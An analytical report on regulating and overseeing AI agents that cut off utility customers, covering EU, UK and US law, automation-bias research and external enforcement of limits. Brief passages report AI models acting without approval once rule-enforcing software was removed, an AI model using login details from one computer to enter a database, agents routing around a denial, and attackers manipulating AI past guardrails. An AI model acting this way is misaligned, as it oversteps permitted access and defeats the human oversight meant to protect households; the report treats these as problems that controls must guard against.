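The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, applies most of its duties to AI intended for certain sensitive purposes, which it calls high-risk. Companies may still make and use these systems, but they must manage the risks, keep logs and give people the means to oversee the systems. An annex lists eight sensitive areas. The agent in the example might come under critical infrastructure or essential services.

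The critical infrastructure entry covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. As passed in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's preamble describes components that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety, such as systems that monitor water pressure. An agent that collects debts doesn't have that purpose, though it might seem to meet the second condition because a mistake could leave somebody without oxygen.

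The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026 and consulted on them until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the draft separates safety functions from optimisation and quality control. Debt collection looks much closer to optimisation. An agent that chose which debtors to cut off would therefore probably not be high-risk as critical infrastructure, whereas one that chose which feeders to cut in a shortage probably would be, because it would help keep the grid from collapsing.

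Part of the essential services entry concerns public authorities that grant, reduce or withdraw public assistance, but a city-owned utility that sells electricity isn't obviously giving assistance. The entry also covers AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness. According to the preamble, credit scores are high-risk partly because they determine who gets housing, electricity and telephone service.

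A customer who pays at the end of the month has had a month's electricity on credit, so a payment-risk score is much like a credit score. The agent in the example is probably high-risk because it judged that the customer was unlikely to pay. An agent that cut off every account 45 days overdue would probably not be high-risk, because it wouldn't evaluate anyone. It would face lighter rules even though it would also cut off customers who always pay late but do pay.

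A supplier couldn't easily avoid the category by rearranging the work. Under the draft guidelines, companies must assess a system made of several agents as a whole, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Programs that separately score customers, pick accounts and send commands would therefore count as one system. Having a clerk approve each cut wouldn't change the category either, as Addleshaw Goddard explains, because the category depends on the system's purpose. The Act exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision, but not if they profile people, as payment-risk scoring does.

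The agent's legal category affects the household's rights. If the agent is high-risk as a credit-scoring system, the supplier must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, and a customer who loses power can demand a clear explanation of the agent's role in the decision. The Act exempts critical infrastructure from both duties. If a consumer group persuaded a court to treat the agent as a safety component, the household would gain oversight and logs but might lose the right to an explanation.

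The Act's oversight duty also does not require anyone to approve each output. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it. A supervisor who watched a dashboard while the agent cut off 300 homes a day might satisfy the Act. High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and the companies that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. That is short for this kind of work. British Gas agreed in 2026 to compensate customers for treatment that went back to 2018, and logs from 2018 kept for only six months would have been gone long before then.

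These duties do not yet apply to systems in the listed areas. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 7 May the EU agreed in principle to postpone them, the legal news site Mondaq reported, and they now start on 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will generally cover a system already in use only if its design changes significantly. A private supplier that installed the agent in November 2027 and kept its design unchanged might stay outside the rules for years, though few companies go that long without changing their software.

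### The right to a human decision

The European General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already covers the example. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. Losing electricity surely qualifies as a serious effect, and no employee was involved in the decision.

Article 22 allows a company to automate such a decision in three cases: if the customer has explicitly consented, if a law authorises it, or if it is necessary for a contract. A supplier would probably rely on the contract exception. But suppliers used clerks to collect debts for decades, so it would be hard to argue that an agent is necessary. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

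A supplier that uses the contract or consent exception must still let the customer reach a person, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 does not require the supplier to arrange this before the cut, so the household might get its human review only after the power has gone off, which would be too late for someone who needs oxygen. The EU's electricity rules bar a supplier from disconnecting a customer over a disputed matter while the complaint is open. Together, the two laws protect a customer who objects in time quite well, but they do much less for one who never opened the disconnection notice.

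In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that people will pay their debts. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. A supplier that bought payment-risk scores and nearly always followed them would have the same difficulty avoiding Article 22, even if a clerk sent every disconnect command.

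The court went further in 2025, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data had led to the result, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. A utility might find this harder to provide for an AI agent that read three years of emails before deciding than for a simple score, because the explanation a language model writes isn't necessarily the reason for its decision.

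Data-protection law can also make it harder to protect the right people. The GDPR restricts the use of health data, and automated decisions based on such data need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Searching old calls for mentions of an oxygen machine would mean processing health data, so a European supplier would need a clear legal basis for the search, even if its only purpose was to prevent a disconnection. The person in the example never registered the machine, so the supplier has no consent to rely on.

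Article 22 protects individuals, so it doesn't cover a small company that loses power. It probably doesn't cover load shedding by feeder either, because software that ranks power lines doesn't need to use personal data. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies there have more freedom to make significant automated decisions if they tell people and offer human review, unless the decision is based on health or similarly sensitive data.

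### California's bill

In February 2026 the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 1011, which would have gone much further than the EU in regulating the "automated decision systems" of electricity and gas utilities. According to an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, a utility would have needed a way for qualified staff to override any such system and a log of everything the system did. Before using the system, the utility would have had to run a trial of 18 months (or another period set by the regulator) in which people audited and approved every change. A person would have had to review and approve every outcome of a high-risk system, and for engineering decisions that person would have had to be a licensed engineer. The system could not have carried out actions or updated records by itself. The utility would also have had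 to file a safety plan with its regulator.

The agent in the example would count as an automated decision system because it replaces a person's judgement and affects people, but it is much less clear that it would be high-risk. The bill's high-risk list includes systems that issue or prioritise "operational actions, such as switching", and a remote disconnection does open a switch. But the other actions in that entry include isolating faults, moving load between circuits and adjusting gas flow, and nothing on the list refers to bills or customers.

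The household's protection would have depended on whether a regulator read "switching" to include the switch in a meter. If so, the bill would have barred the agent from sending the command at all. If not, the agent could have sent commands by itself after completing the trial, and the supplier would have had to keep a log and let staff override the agent.

Labour unions, including Engineers and Scientists of California and three local branches of the Utility Workers Union of America, sponsored the bill. McNerney argued that AI can make things up, and that without human oversight it could cause equipment failures or cut off thousands of people. The bill was also meant to protect jobs. Utilities would have had to give unions 180 days' notice of any system that materially changed their members' work, and could not have laid off certain technical staff because of a high-risk system until they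 had exhausted other options. Human oversight and job protection support each other to some extent, because overriding software takes people who still know how to do the work.

Utilities and the committee's staff objected that the bill would cover automatic reclosers. The same objection applies to gas valves that shut when a sensor detects an earthquake. Waiting for a person to approve either device's action would defeat its purpose. The California Municipal Utilities Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems. San Diego Gas & Electric and Southern California Gas opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

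The objection seems right about reclosers, but it supports a narrower definition rather than no rule. A legislature could require approval only where the software chooses which customer to cut off, or where nobody fixed its response in advance. Reclosers would be exempt because they don't choose customers and their response is set in advance.

The bill's incident reporting rule would also have suited a grid failure better than a series of wrongful disconnections. A utility would have had 24 hours to report an automated decision that interrupted service to more than 500 customers. If an agent wrongly cut off 400 homes, the utility might have had nothing to report unless it recognised a safety hazard. The committee's staff noted that existing rules are stricter in some ways, because private utilities must already report a death or hospitalisation within two hours during working hours, or within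 four hours at other times.

The staff recommended replacing most of this. Under their version, the California Public Utilities Commission would write standards for AI models, and electric companies would file plans describing which models they use and how they keep them from harming safety, affordability and reliability. The commission could prohibit a model that would cause such harm. The rule would presumably not cover reclosers, but it would cover a language-model agent. The staff's list of minimum standards includes neither human approval nor any check on wrongful disconnections, so customers would have those protections only if the commission added them.

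The committee passed the bill by 13 votes to 3 on 13 April. LegiScan's *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026) records two more committee votes in favour and amendments on 22 April and 18 May. On 28 May the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at McNerney's own request, without a full Senate vote. The two-year session has since ended, so these rules would need a new bill.

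McNerney's earlier bill, SB 833 (2025), would have required human oversight of AI systems used with critical infrastructure. In April 2026 it was still pending in the Assembly, the legislature's other chamber, and unless it passed before the session ended, it has lapsed too. Two broader bills are more relevant to the household's problem. SB 420, also pending in the Assembly that April, would have given people a right to know when an automated system had been used on them and to appeal its decision where technically feasible. AB 1018, which was on the Senate's inactive file, would have regulated systems that make "consequential decisions" about people.

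### New York's inventory

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report how they use AI. The audit covers gas, water and electricity (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). Each utility must file a complete inventory of its AI uses, along with its policies and procedures (Utility Dive, *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, 2026). The reports are due twice a year and must state what kind of model each use involves, such as classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). The first filings were due within 60 days, in mid-November.

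The commission asked because it did not know how much the state's utilities use AI. It did know that Con Edison uses AI in customer service and inspections, and that the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone images of vegetation. The commission listed hallucinations, bias, misconfiguration and cyberattacks among its concerns, and it intends to compare the utilities' procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI.

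Its definition of an AI system is broad, covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. The disconnection agent clearly qualifies, as does a payment-risk score. A fixed rule that sends every account over $150 to the disconnection queue might qualify too.

The order would require utilities to tell the regulator about the agent but wouldn't limit what it does. A utility that switched on its agent the day after a filing could run it for about six months before having to report it. The household would not be told directly. The inventory would list uses rather than outcomes, so the commission would have to ask separately how many people the agent had cut off wrongly. Still, the regulator has to know about an agent before it can limit it, and providing the list would be a small burden on utilities.

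Customers in other states may not find out even that much. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, announced in September that it would use AI agents to run multi-step processes autonomously. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said that people would remain responsible for accountability and risk management. The processes may well be routine office tasks, but nobody outside the utility can check, because it declined to tell Utility Dive which ones it meant to automate.

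### Montana's law

Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A grid operator that let an agent open breakers would presumably need such a policy. A supplier whose agent disconnects one household could argue that it is only managing an account, not controlling infrastructure. If the law does apply, the supplier must have a policy, but it doesn't need a person to approve each disconnection.

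Montana's Right to Compute Act mainly protects people's use of computers from government restrictions, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A state regulator might have to defend a ban on AI agents ordering disconnections under the same Act that calls for utilities to have a risk policy. Protecting people on medical equipment would probably be a compelling interest, but a flat ban might fail for being too broad.

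### Advice for industrial systems

The most direct warning about language models comes from voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, because the models may be unreliable and can invent false information.

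"Safety" here means physical safety, and the examples of dangerous systems include dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic. A smart meter with a switch fits the definition of operational technology because it is a programmable device that changes something physical. But disconnecting a customer over an unpaid bill looks like a business decision, so the warning, read literally, probably doesn't cover the agent in the example. The reason for the warning still applies, because a model that invented a missed payment would put the person on oxygen in physical danger.

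Other parts of the guidance fit the example better. The agencies arrange a company's computers in levels, from sensors and switches at the bottom to business systems at the top. They expect language models to work mostly at the top, perhaps on data copied out of the control systems. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control systems without giving outside systems permanent access. A disconnection agent would sit among the business systems and send commands down to the switches. A utility that followed this advice could let the agent read meter data but would not let it send commands to the meters.

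The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can grow before anyone notices them. They recommend logs that identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, and thresholds for returning to ordinary software. Their worked example is a system that predicts when a generator will need maintenance, which is much less risky than an agent with access to switches. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that current technical standards for AI were written mostly for office computing.

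*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) sets out NIST's plan to adapt its AI framework to critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley want the profile to address the need for predictable behaviour, explanations and safe failure. Predictability is a problem for agents built on language models because developers usually build some randomness into the output, according to CISA's guidance. The paper's eight examples of AI in infrastructure include robots, agents that respond to cyberattacks, and software that helps data centres through emergencies, but none deals with customers' accounts.

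The profile will also be voluntary, but other rules could give it some legal force. Montana's law already refers utilities to NIST's framework, and New York's commission could use it as one of the accepted frameworks for judging utilities' procedures. If the finished profile leaves out disconnections, a utility could follow it closely and still have no plan for an agent that chooses the wrong house to disconnect. NIST has asked for examples of gaps in existing guidance, so a consumer group could submit this one.

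Ofgem took a similar approach in Britain in May 2025, with guidance on the ethical use of AI. The regulator asks energy companies to aim for safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability, and to have suitable governance and trained staff, but the guidance creates no new duties. Because it covers fairness and customers, it offers a household in debt more than the American guidance does. Ofgem's ordinary licence conditions do far more for that household. For example, a supplier must make a welfare visit before forcing a switch to prepayment, and that visit might reveal an oxygen machine in the home.

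### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | What it leaves open for a debt cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Makers and users of listed systems, from December 2027 | Risk management, human oversight, logs kept at least six months | Probably covers agents that score customers, but not ones that apply a simple cutoff; no approval of each cut |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people by automated means alone | An exception that allows the decision; usually a right to human review | The review can come after the power is off |
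| SB 1011, as introduced | Nobody; the bill stalled in May 2026 | Override, log and 18-month trial for all systems; human approval and safety plan for high-risk ones | Unclear whether a meter switch counts as "switching" |
| New York's order | The state's gas, water and electric utilities | An inventory of AI uses and policies, twice a year | No limit on what an agent may do |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Those who use AI to control critical infrastructure | A reasonable risk management policy | Unclear whether cutting off one home is control of infrastructure |
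| CISA's principles | Nobody; voluntary | People involved in active control; no safety decisions by language models | Treats safety as a matter of industrial equipment |
| Sheh and Stanley's concept note | Nobody; a plan for voluntary guidance | Nothing yet | No example involves customers |
| Ofgem's AI guidance | Nobody directly; licence conditions still apply | Good practice on safety, security, fairness and sustainability | No specific limit on automated cuts |

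## Can human approval stop a wrong cut?

British law already requires human approval before an energy company can enter a home and fit a prepayment meter without consent. The company needs a warrant from a magistrate, usually a volunteer judge in a local court. In 2022 magistrates approved more than 1,000 of these warrants a day, according to the BBC's *Courts waved through warrants to forcefit prepayment meters*. Companies' representatives sent in spreadsheets of 100 to 1,000 cases, and in pilots a hearing dealt with a whole batch in 15 minutes at most, or about one to nine seconds per home. Robin Cantrill-Fenwick, who stepped down as a magistrate that August, told the BBC that magistrates "were doing nothing more than rubber stamping".

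The courts brought in stricter rules in April 2024, but checks remained limited. Nation.Cymru's *Government and judge back secretive courts for warrants to break into homes* (2026) reports that in November 2024 a debt company's agent asked Uxbridge Magistrates' Court for warrants for more than 100 homes. The magistrate examined 10 applications and found that two had broken the rules on warning the occupier. The agent withdrew those two, two more applications were checked and passed, and the magistrate approved the rest of the batch. If the other applications failed at the same rate as these 12, about 15 of them were also faulty, though 12 is too few for a firm estimate.

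An AI agent that proposed cuts would give its reviewers a similar list every day. Human approval means that a person must accept a proposed cut before the system carries it out. This protects customers only if the reviewers notice mistakes and can act on them.

### How often people notice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system didn't flag.

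*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment in which 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system, a task designed to resemble control-room work. Fourteen worked unaided. The other 42 had software that diagnosed faults, and were told that it wasn't perfect and that they should check it. The software was right 18 times in a row and then wrong once. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked unaided identified the same fault correctly.

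Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to spot the mistake. They spent no longer on these readings than on earlier ones, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues asked people right afterwards what the readings had been. Five people had accepted the wrong diagnosis after checking everything, and four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. A record that a reviewer opened a customer's file is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer took it in.

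Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly.

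A much larger and more recent test used Claude Code, a current product in which one of Anthropic's AI models writes and runs software and can ask the user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

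Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make standard an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. But Claude Code's users seem to have a similar habit in ordinary use, approving 97% of requests to run a command, though most of these are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans the model asks them to approve, so they seem quite able to refuse when a request is worth reading.

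Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a higher rate. Thirty-four people with no software background approved or refused each of 18 actions by an agent on a simulated day, taking about eight seconds over each. Seven of the actions went beyond the agent's task, and people blocked 59.6% of those. Some of the seven were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so people may have willingly allowed them. Another 35 people first wrote standing rules for the agent. They mostly set the rules to "ask", and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked them about, compared with 40% in the group without rules.

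Some studies find much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't, and the effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks like those in their jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A utility's reviewers would be doing their own job, so they might do better than paid testers. But they would review cuts for months, whereas these experiments lasted hours at most.

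### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 disconnections a day. This is plausible for a large company, since PG&E's forecast of 380,000 cuts for 2011 comes to about 1,500 per working day. If N is the number of proposals, t the minutes a reviewer spends on each and h the hours a reviewer works in a day, the utility needs

Nt / 60h

reviewers. At five minutes each, the work takes about 167 hours, or 28 people at six hours a day. If a share e of the proposals is wrong and the reviewers catch a share d of those, the number of wrong cuts that go through is

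Ne(1 − d).

With 1% wrong and 70% caught, that is 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 6 a day, or about 1,500 in a working year.

The 1% is realistic. In the Australian state of Victoria, 141 of 12,718 disconnections (1.1%) in early 2017 were reported as wrongful, according to the Australian Energy Council (2017). The true share may be higher. The state's regulator, the Essential Services Commission, reported in its *Energy Retailers Compliance Report 2014 15* that the energy ombudsman had identified 80% of the reported cases, so wrongful cuts probably went uncounted when the customer didn't complain.

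The 70% is harder to defend. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With a plain prompt, the median decision took 16 seconds, and people caught 45% of the unsafe requests. When the screen showed the user's original instructions and linked the evidence to the request, people took 33 seconds and caught 76%. The table applies the rates from these experiments to the 20 wrong cuts a day, but the rates come from other tasks and give only a sense of the range.

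| Share of wrong cuts caught | Source of the rate | Wrong cuts a day that go through |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 5 |
| 70% | Assumption | 6 |
| 57% | Manzey and colleagues, first wrong diagnosis | 9 |
| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 11 |
| 14% | Anthropic, all testers | 17 |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 19 |

At 16 seconds each, two people could review all 2,000 proposals in a day. This would save 26 salaries, but if the reviewers caught 45% of the wrong cuts, five more households a day would wrongly lose power. The evidence on the effects of haste is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, found that time pressure made errors more severe but no more frequent. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that interruptions and harder tasks did not change how often people made errors.

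Repetition may matter more. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case handles 72 a day and reaches the fiftieth in the fifth hour. If reviewers tired as Anthropic's testers did, they would catch very few wrong proposals in the afternoon. Each would also see only three or four wrong proposals a week. Hossain's volunteers had far more reason to stay alert, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

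Human review becomes less effective as the agent becomes more accurate. If only 0.1% of the proposals are wrong, each reviewer sees a wrong one about every 14 working days and may well stop looking for them. Even if the reviewers then caught only 5%, about two wrong cuts a day would go through, which is better for customers than six. But the 28 reviewers would stop only one wrong cut every ten days, and this would take them about 1,700 hours of work.

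The formula also assumes that mistakes occur at random, which is often false. Energy Magazine's *Momentum Energy ordered to pay compensation over disconnections* (2019) reported that the retailer had to compensate more than 850 Victorians because its notice left out a sentence saying that it could disconnect customers with smart meters remotely. A reviewer who checked only that a notice had been sent would have approved all of these cuts.

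Checking a small sample carefully works better against this kind of fault than looking quickly at every order. If a fault affects a tenth of a day's 2,000 orders, a random sample of 30 has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of including at least one of them. Spending half an hour on each sampled order takes 15 hours, compared with 167 hours for spending five minutes on every order. The sample helps only if reviewers hold the whole batch after a single failure until somebody finds the cause, which the magistrate in Uxbridge didn't do. It is less useful for catching scattered mistakes, because if 1% of orders are wrong at random, the sample will miss all of them about three days in four.

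### What makes approval real

Reviewers should see the customer's record and decide for themselves before they see the agent's proposal. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on an AI if they had to decide first. Explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first but still gave up a correct one for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher.

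The evidence also has to come from a source other than the agent's summary. Hossain and colleagues took theirs from a record of what the agent had done. Adding these facts in time order raised the share of unsafe requests caught from 45% to 68%. Arranging the same facts around the consequence raised it to 76%, but the second increase could be due to chance.

For a disconnection, the facts would include past payments, notes of calls, proof that the notices arrived and the day's weather forecast. But a reviewer who reads only the billing system will miss a lost medical flag, just as a second program would. A second look can add little, as in Anthropic's test, where the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed. People add most when they can find out something the software can't. A utility would probably do better to have reviewers spend the five minutes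 phoning the household than rereading the agent's file, and to arrange a visit when nobody answers.

Refusing a cut has to be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra effort. A screen that approves a cut with one click but demands a written reason for a refusal would therefore lead to more wrong cuts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. Since an agent could propose cutting off the same household again under another reason code, a refusal should also block cuts to that account under every code until a person lifts the block.

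Nobody seems to have tested whether scoring reviewers on speed makes them careless, but there is indirect evidence. Five of the studies in the 2025 survey that found automation bias used online workers, who try to finish many tasks quickly and had no stake in these tasks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. A clerk with a target of 200 approvals a day would have the same reason to stop reading each request. The incentive can affect a whole institution too. For example, the English courts earn a fee for each warrant application.

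Planted errors, which let approvers see the software fail, have the best support. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, with 88 students, 9 of the 44 who had never seen the software fail accepted its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. All 88 knew it could fail, so seeing a failure made the difference. This fits *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that found instructions don't prevent automation bias, even in experts. But the review also found that training doesn't prevent it.

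The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of the 24 participants in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with software that twice failed to raise an alarm. In a later test, 18% of this group overlooked the first missing alarm, compared with 80% of the others. But 74% of all participants then accepted a wrong diagnosis from the software, and the training made no difference to that rate. A utility would therefore need to plant lapsed medical flags, wrong addresses and false accusations of theft, and make sure that approving a planted case sends no command to a meter.

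Planting four errors a day for each reviewer would raise the share of wrong cases from 1% to about 6%, giving reviewers more errors to find. It would also make it possible to measure the share of errors they catch, which is now assumed to be 70%. Over 20 working days, 28 reviewers would see 2,240 planted cases, enough to estimate that share to within about two percentage points.

### Before, during or after

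Some cuts happen too fast for anybody to approve. When a relay detects a fault on a transmission line, the breaker typically has to open within about a tenth of a second, and a person needs longer than that just to react to a light. Utilities raised this problem about reclosers when they opposed California's SB 1011. Engineers can still approve the settings beforehand and review the device's actions afterwards.

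Waiting another day for human review makes almost no difference to a company collecting a debt. A household that uses $150 of electricity a month adds about $5 a day to what it owes, and British companies already have to wait a month after an unpaid bill before they apply for a warrant. At $40 an hour, five minutes of a clerk's time for the review costs about $3.30, far less than sending a crew.

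Load shedding falls in between. MISO's engineers had 30 minutes in New Orleans, and software can propose an action much faster. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) produces recommendations in under three seconds and leaves the operator to confirm one. An operator has time to approve a list of feeders but not to check 100,000 customers' homes, so the utility has to protect critical sites when it draws up the list. The operator must also remain able to judge the list. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) lists over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms, and recommends that operators keep solving problems by hand.

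*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. For power cuts, the time available matters just as much. In the table, "before" means a person approves the action first, "during" means a person watches and can stop it, and "after" means people review what happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction.

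| Action | Time available | People affected | Ease of reversal | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relay or recloser clears a fault | Under a second | A street to a district | Often automatic, within seconds | After; engineers approve the settings in advance |
| Relays cut load when the grid's frequency drops | Seconds at most | Up to hundreds of thousands | Minutes to hours | After; engineers approve the settings in advance |
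| Load shedding on a grid operator's order | Minutes | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Hours | Before, once for the whole list |
| Shutting off gas at a reported leak | Minutes | Usually one building | Slow; a technician has to visit | After |
| Direct load control | Minutes to hours | Thousands | Easy if customers can override it | During |
| Safety shutoff | Often a day or more | Everyone on the lines | Slow; crews have to inspect the lines | Before, and again when the latest forecast arrives |
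| Disconnection for debt | Days | One home per order | Minutes for the switch, but some harm is permanent | Before, for each home |
| Cut for suspected theft | Days, unless there is a danger | One home per order | As for debt | Before, following an inspection |
| Restoring electricity after payment | As little as possible | One home | Easy | After |

After disconnecting a home for debt, a utility can restore power within minutes, but it can correct only the mistakes it hears about, and it can't reverse a death caused by a ventilator losing power. That is a good reason for a person to approve each debt disconnection beforehand, even though it affects only one home. Approval during an action is the weakest choice for anything dangerous, because the damage may be done before the person watching notices. It suits thermostat adjustments because every household can also stop its own adjustment.

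### Who takes the blame

Approval can also shift blame onto staff. If a wrong cut kills somebody, the company can point to a named clerk's recorded approval and call it human error, though the clerk may have had 16 seconds and seen only the agent's summary. In other cases, nobody may take responsibility. After the Uxbridge hearing, Paul Goldspring, the chief magistrate, concluded that courts "do not independently verify information presented to them" and are not regulators, while the government said it expected suppliers to follow the rules. Neither accepted that it was their job to check the other applications.

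Telling people that they are responsible for a decision also doesn't seem to make them more careful. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring with an automated system, people whose instructions stressed their responsibility clicked on the more detailed data 1.8 times on average, compared with 1.7 times in the control group. People who knew that the system made errors clicked 3.1 times.

This objection is right about approval as companies often practise it, but the solution is to hold the right people responsible. CISA's guidance says that "humans are responsible for functional safety" without saying which humans. In a billing office, responsibility should fall mainly on the managers who decide how many cases each clerk reviews, what the screen shows and whether a clerk's refusal stands. A regulator could use planted errors to check how well the reviews work. If reviewers caught 70% of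 them in March, and 30% in April after the company had halved the team, the managers would be responsible for the extra wrong cuts.

A utility that won't pay for proper review would do better to admit that its agent makes the decisions. A clerk who approves everything makes automated decisions look like human ones without protecting anyone.

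## Which limits can be enforced outside the AI?

Human reviewers miss wrong cuts, so a utility also needs limits that work when nobody is paying attention. Separate software and the meter itself can each enforce some of these. They can block some cuts outright, slow the others down and make mistakes easier to undo, but they can't judge whether a household ought to lose its power.

### Why an instruction isn't enough

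A utility could write "never disconnect a customer on the medical register" into the agent's instructions, and the agent would probably obey nearly every time. But a language model reads that instruction along with its other input, including emails from strangers and notes left by other agents, and has to work out in each case whether it applies. If 10,000 protected customers fell behind on their bills and the agent got this right for 99.9% of them, it would cut off about 10.

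A separate program could check the register and refuse to send a disconnection command for any account listed there. It would not read emails, so an email could not cause it to make an exception. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate AI systems into bypassing their guardrails, but to get past the separate program, they would have to break into another computer.

In the trial on the Greek digital twin, the model acted without approval after the researchers removed the software that enforced the rules. Stewart and colleagues want utilities to constrain AI with engineering controls matched to how serious a failure would be.

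A limit is outside the agent only if it would hold whatever the agent did with its access. If the agent can edit the file that contains a daily cap, the cap is just another instruction. The agent must also be unable to change the records the limit depends on or reach the meter by another route. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 used login details from one computer to get into a company's database, so a utility shouldn't leave the password for its meter system on any machine the agent can reach.

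### The agent proposes, another system signs

With narrow permissions, the agent can read accounts and write proposals but can't send commands. A second program checks each proposal against the rules, then either refuses it or signs a command with a secret key. The agent never has the key, so it can't make a command that a meter would accept.

Britain's national smart-meter network already separates these jobs, though it was built for energy suppliers, not AI agents. The Data Communications Company (DCC) runs the network, which connects about 35 million meters. To cut off a home, a supplier sends the DCC a request. The DCC translates it into the meter's format and returns it to the supplier, which checks the translation, signs it and sends it back for delivery. The DCC can't order the cut by itself because it doesn't have the supplier's key, and the supplier can't reach the meter without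 the DCC. Smart Energy Code's *Your Security and Privacy Obligations*, a guide to the network's rulebook, says the arrangements are meant to leave no single point of vulnerability. Suppliers must pass a security assessment before they connect and another every year.

The meter then makes its own check. *CPA Security Characteristic Electricity Smart Metering Equipment* (2021), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, requires meters to reject messages that somebody has altered in transit or copied from an earlier exchange. So an attacker who recorded a genuine disconnect command in March couldn't reuse it in April.

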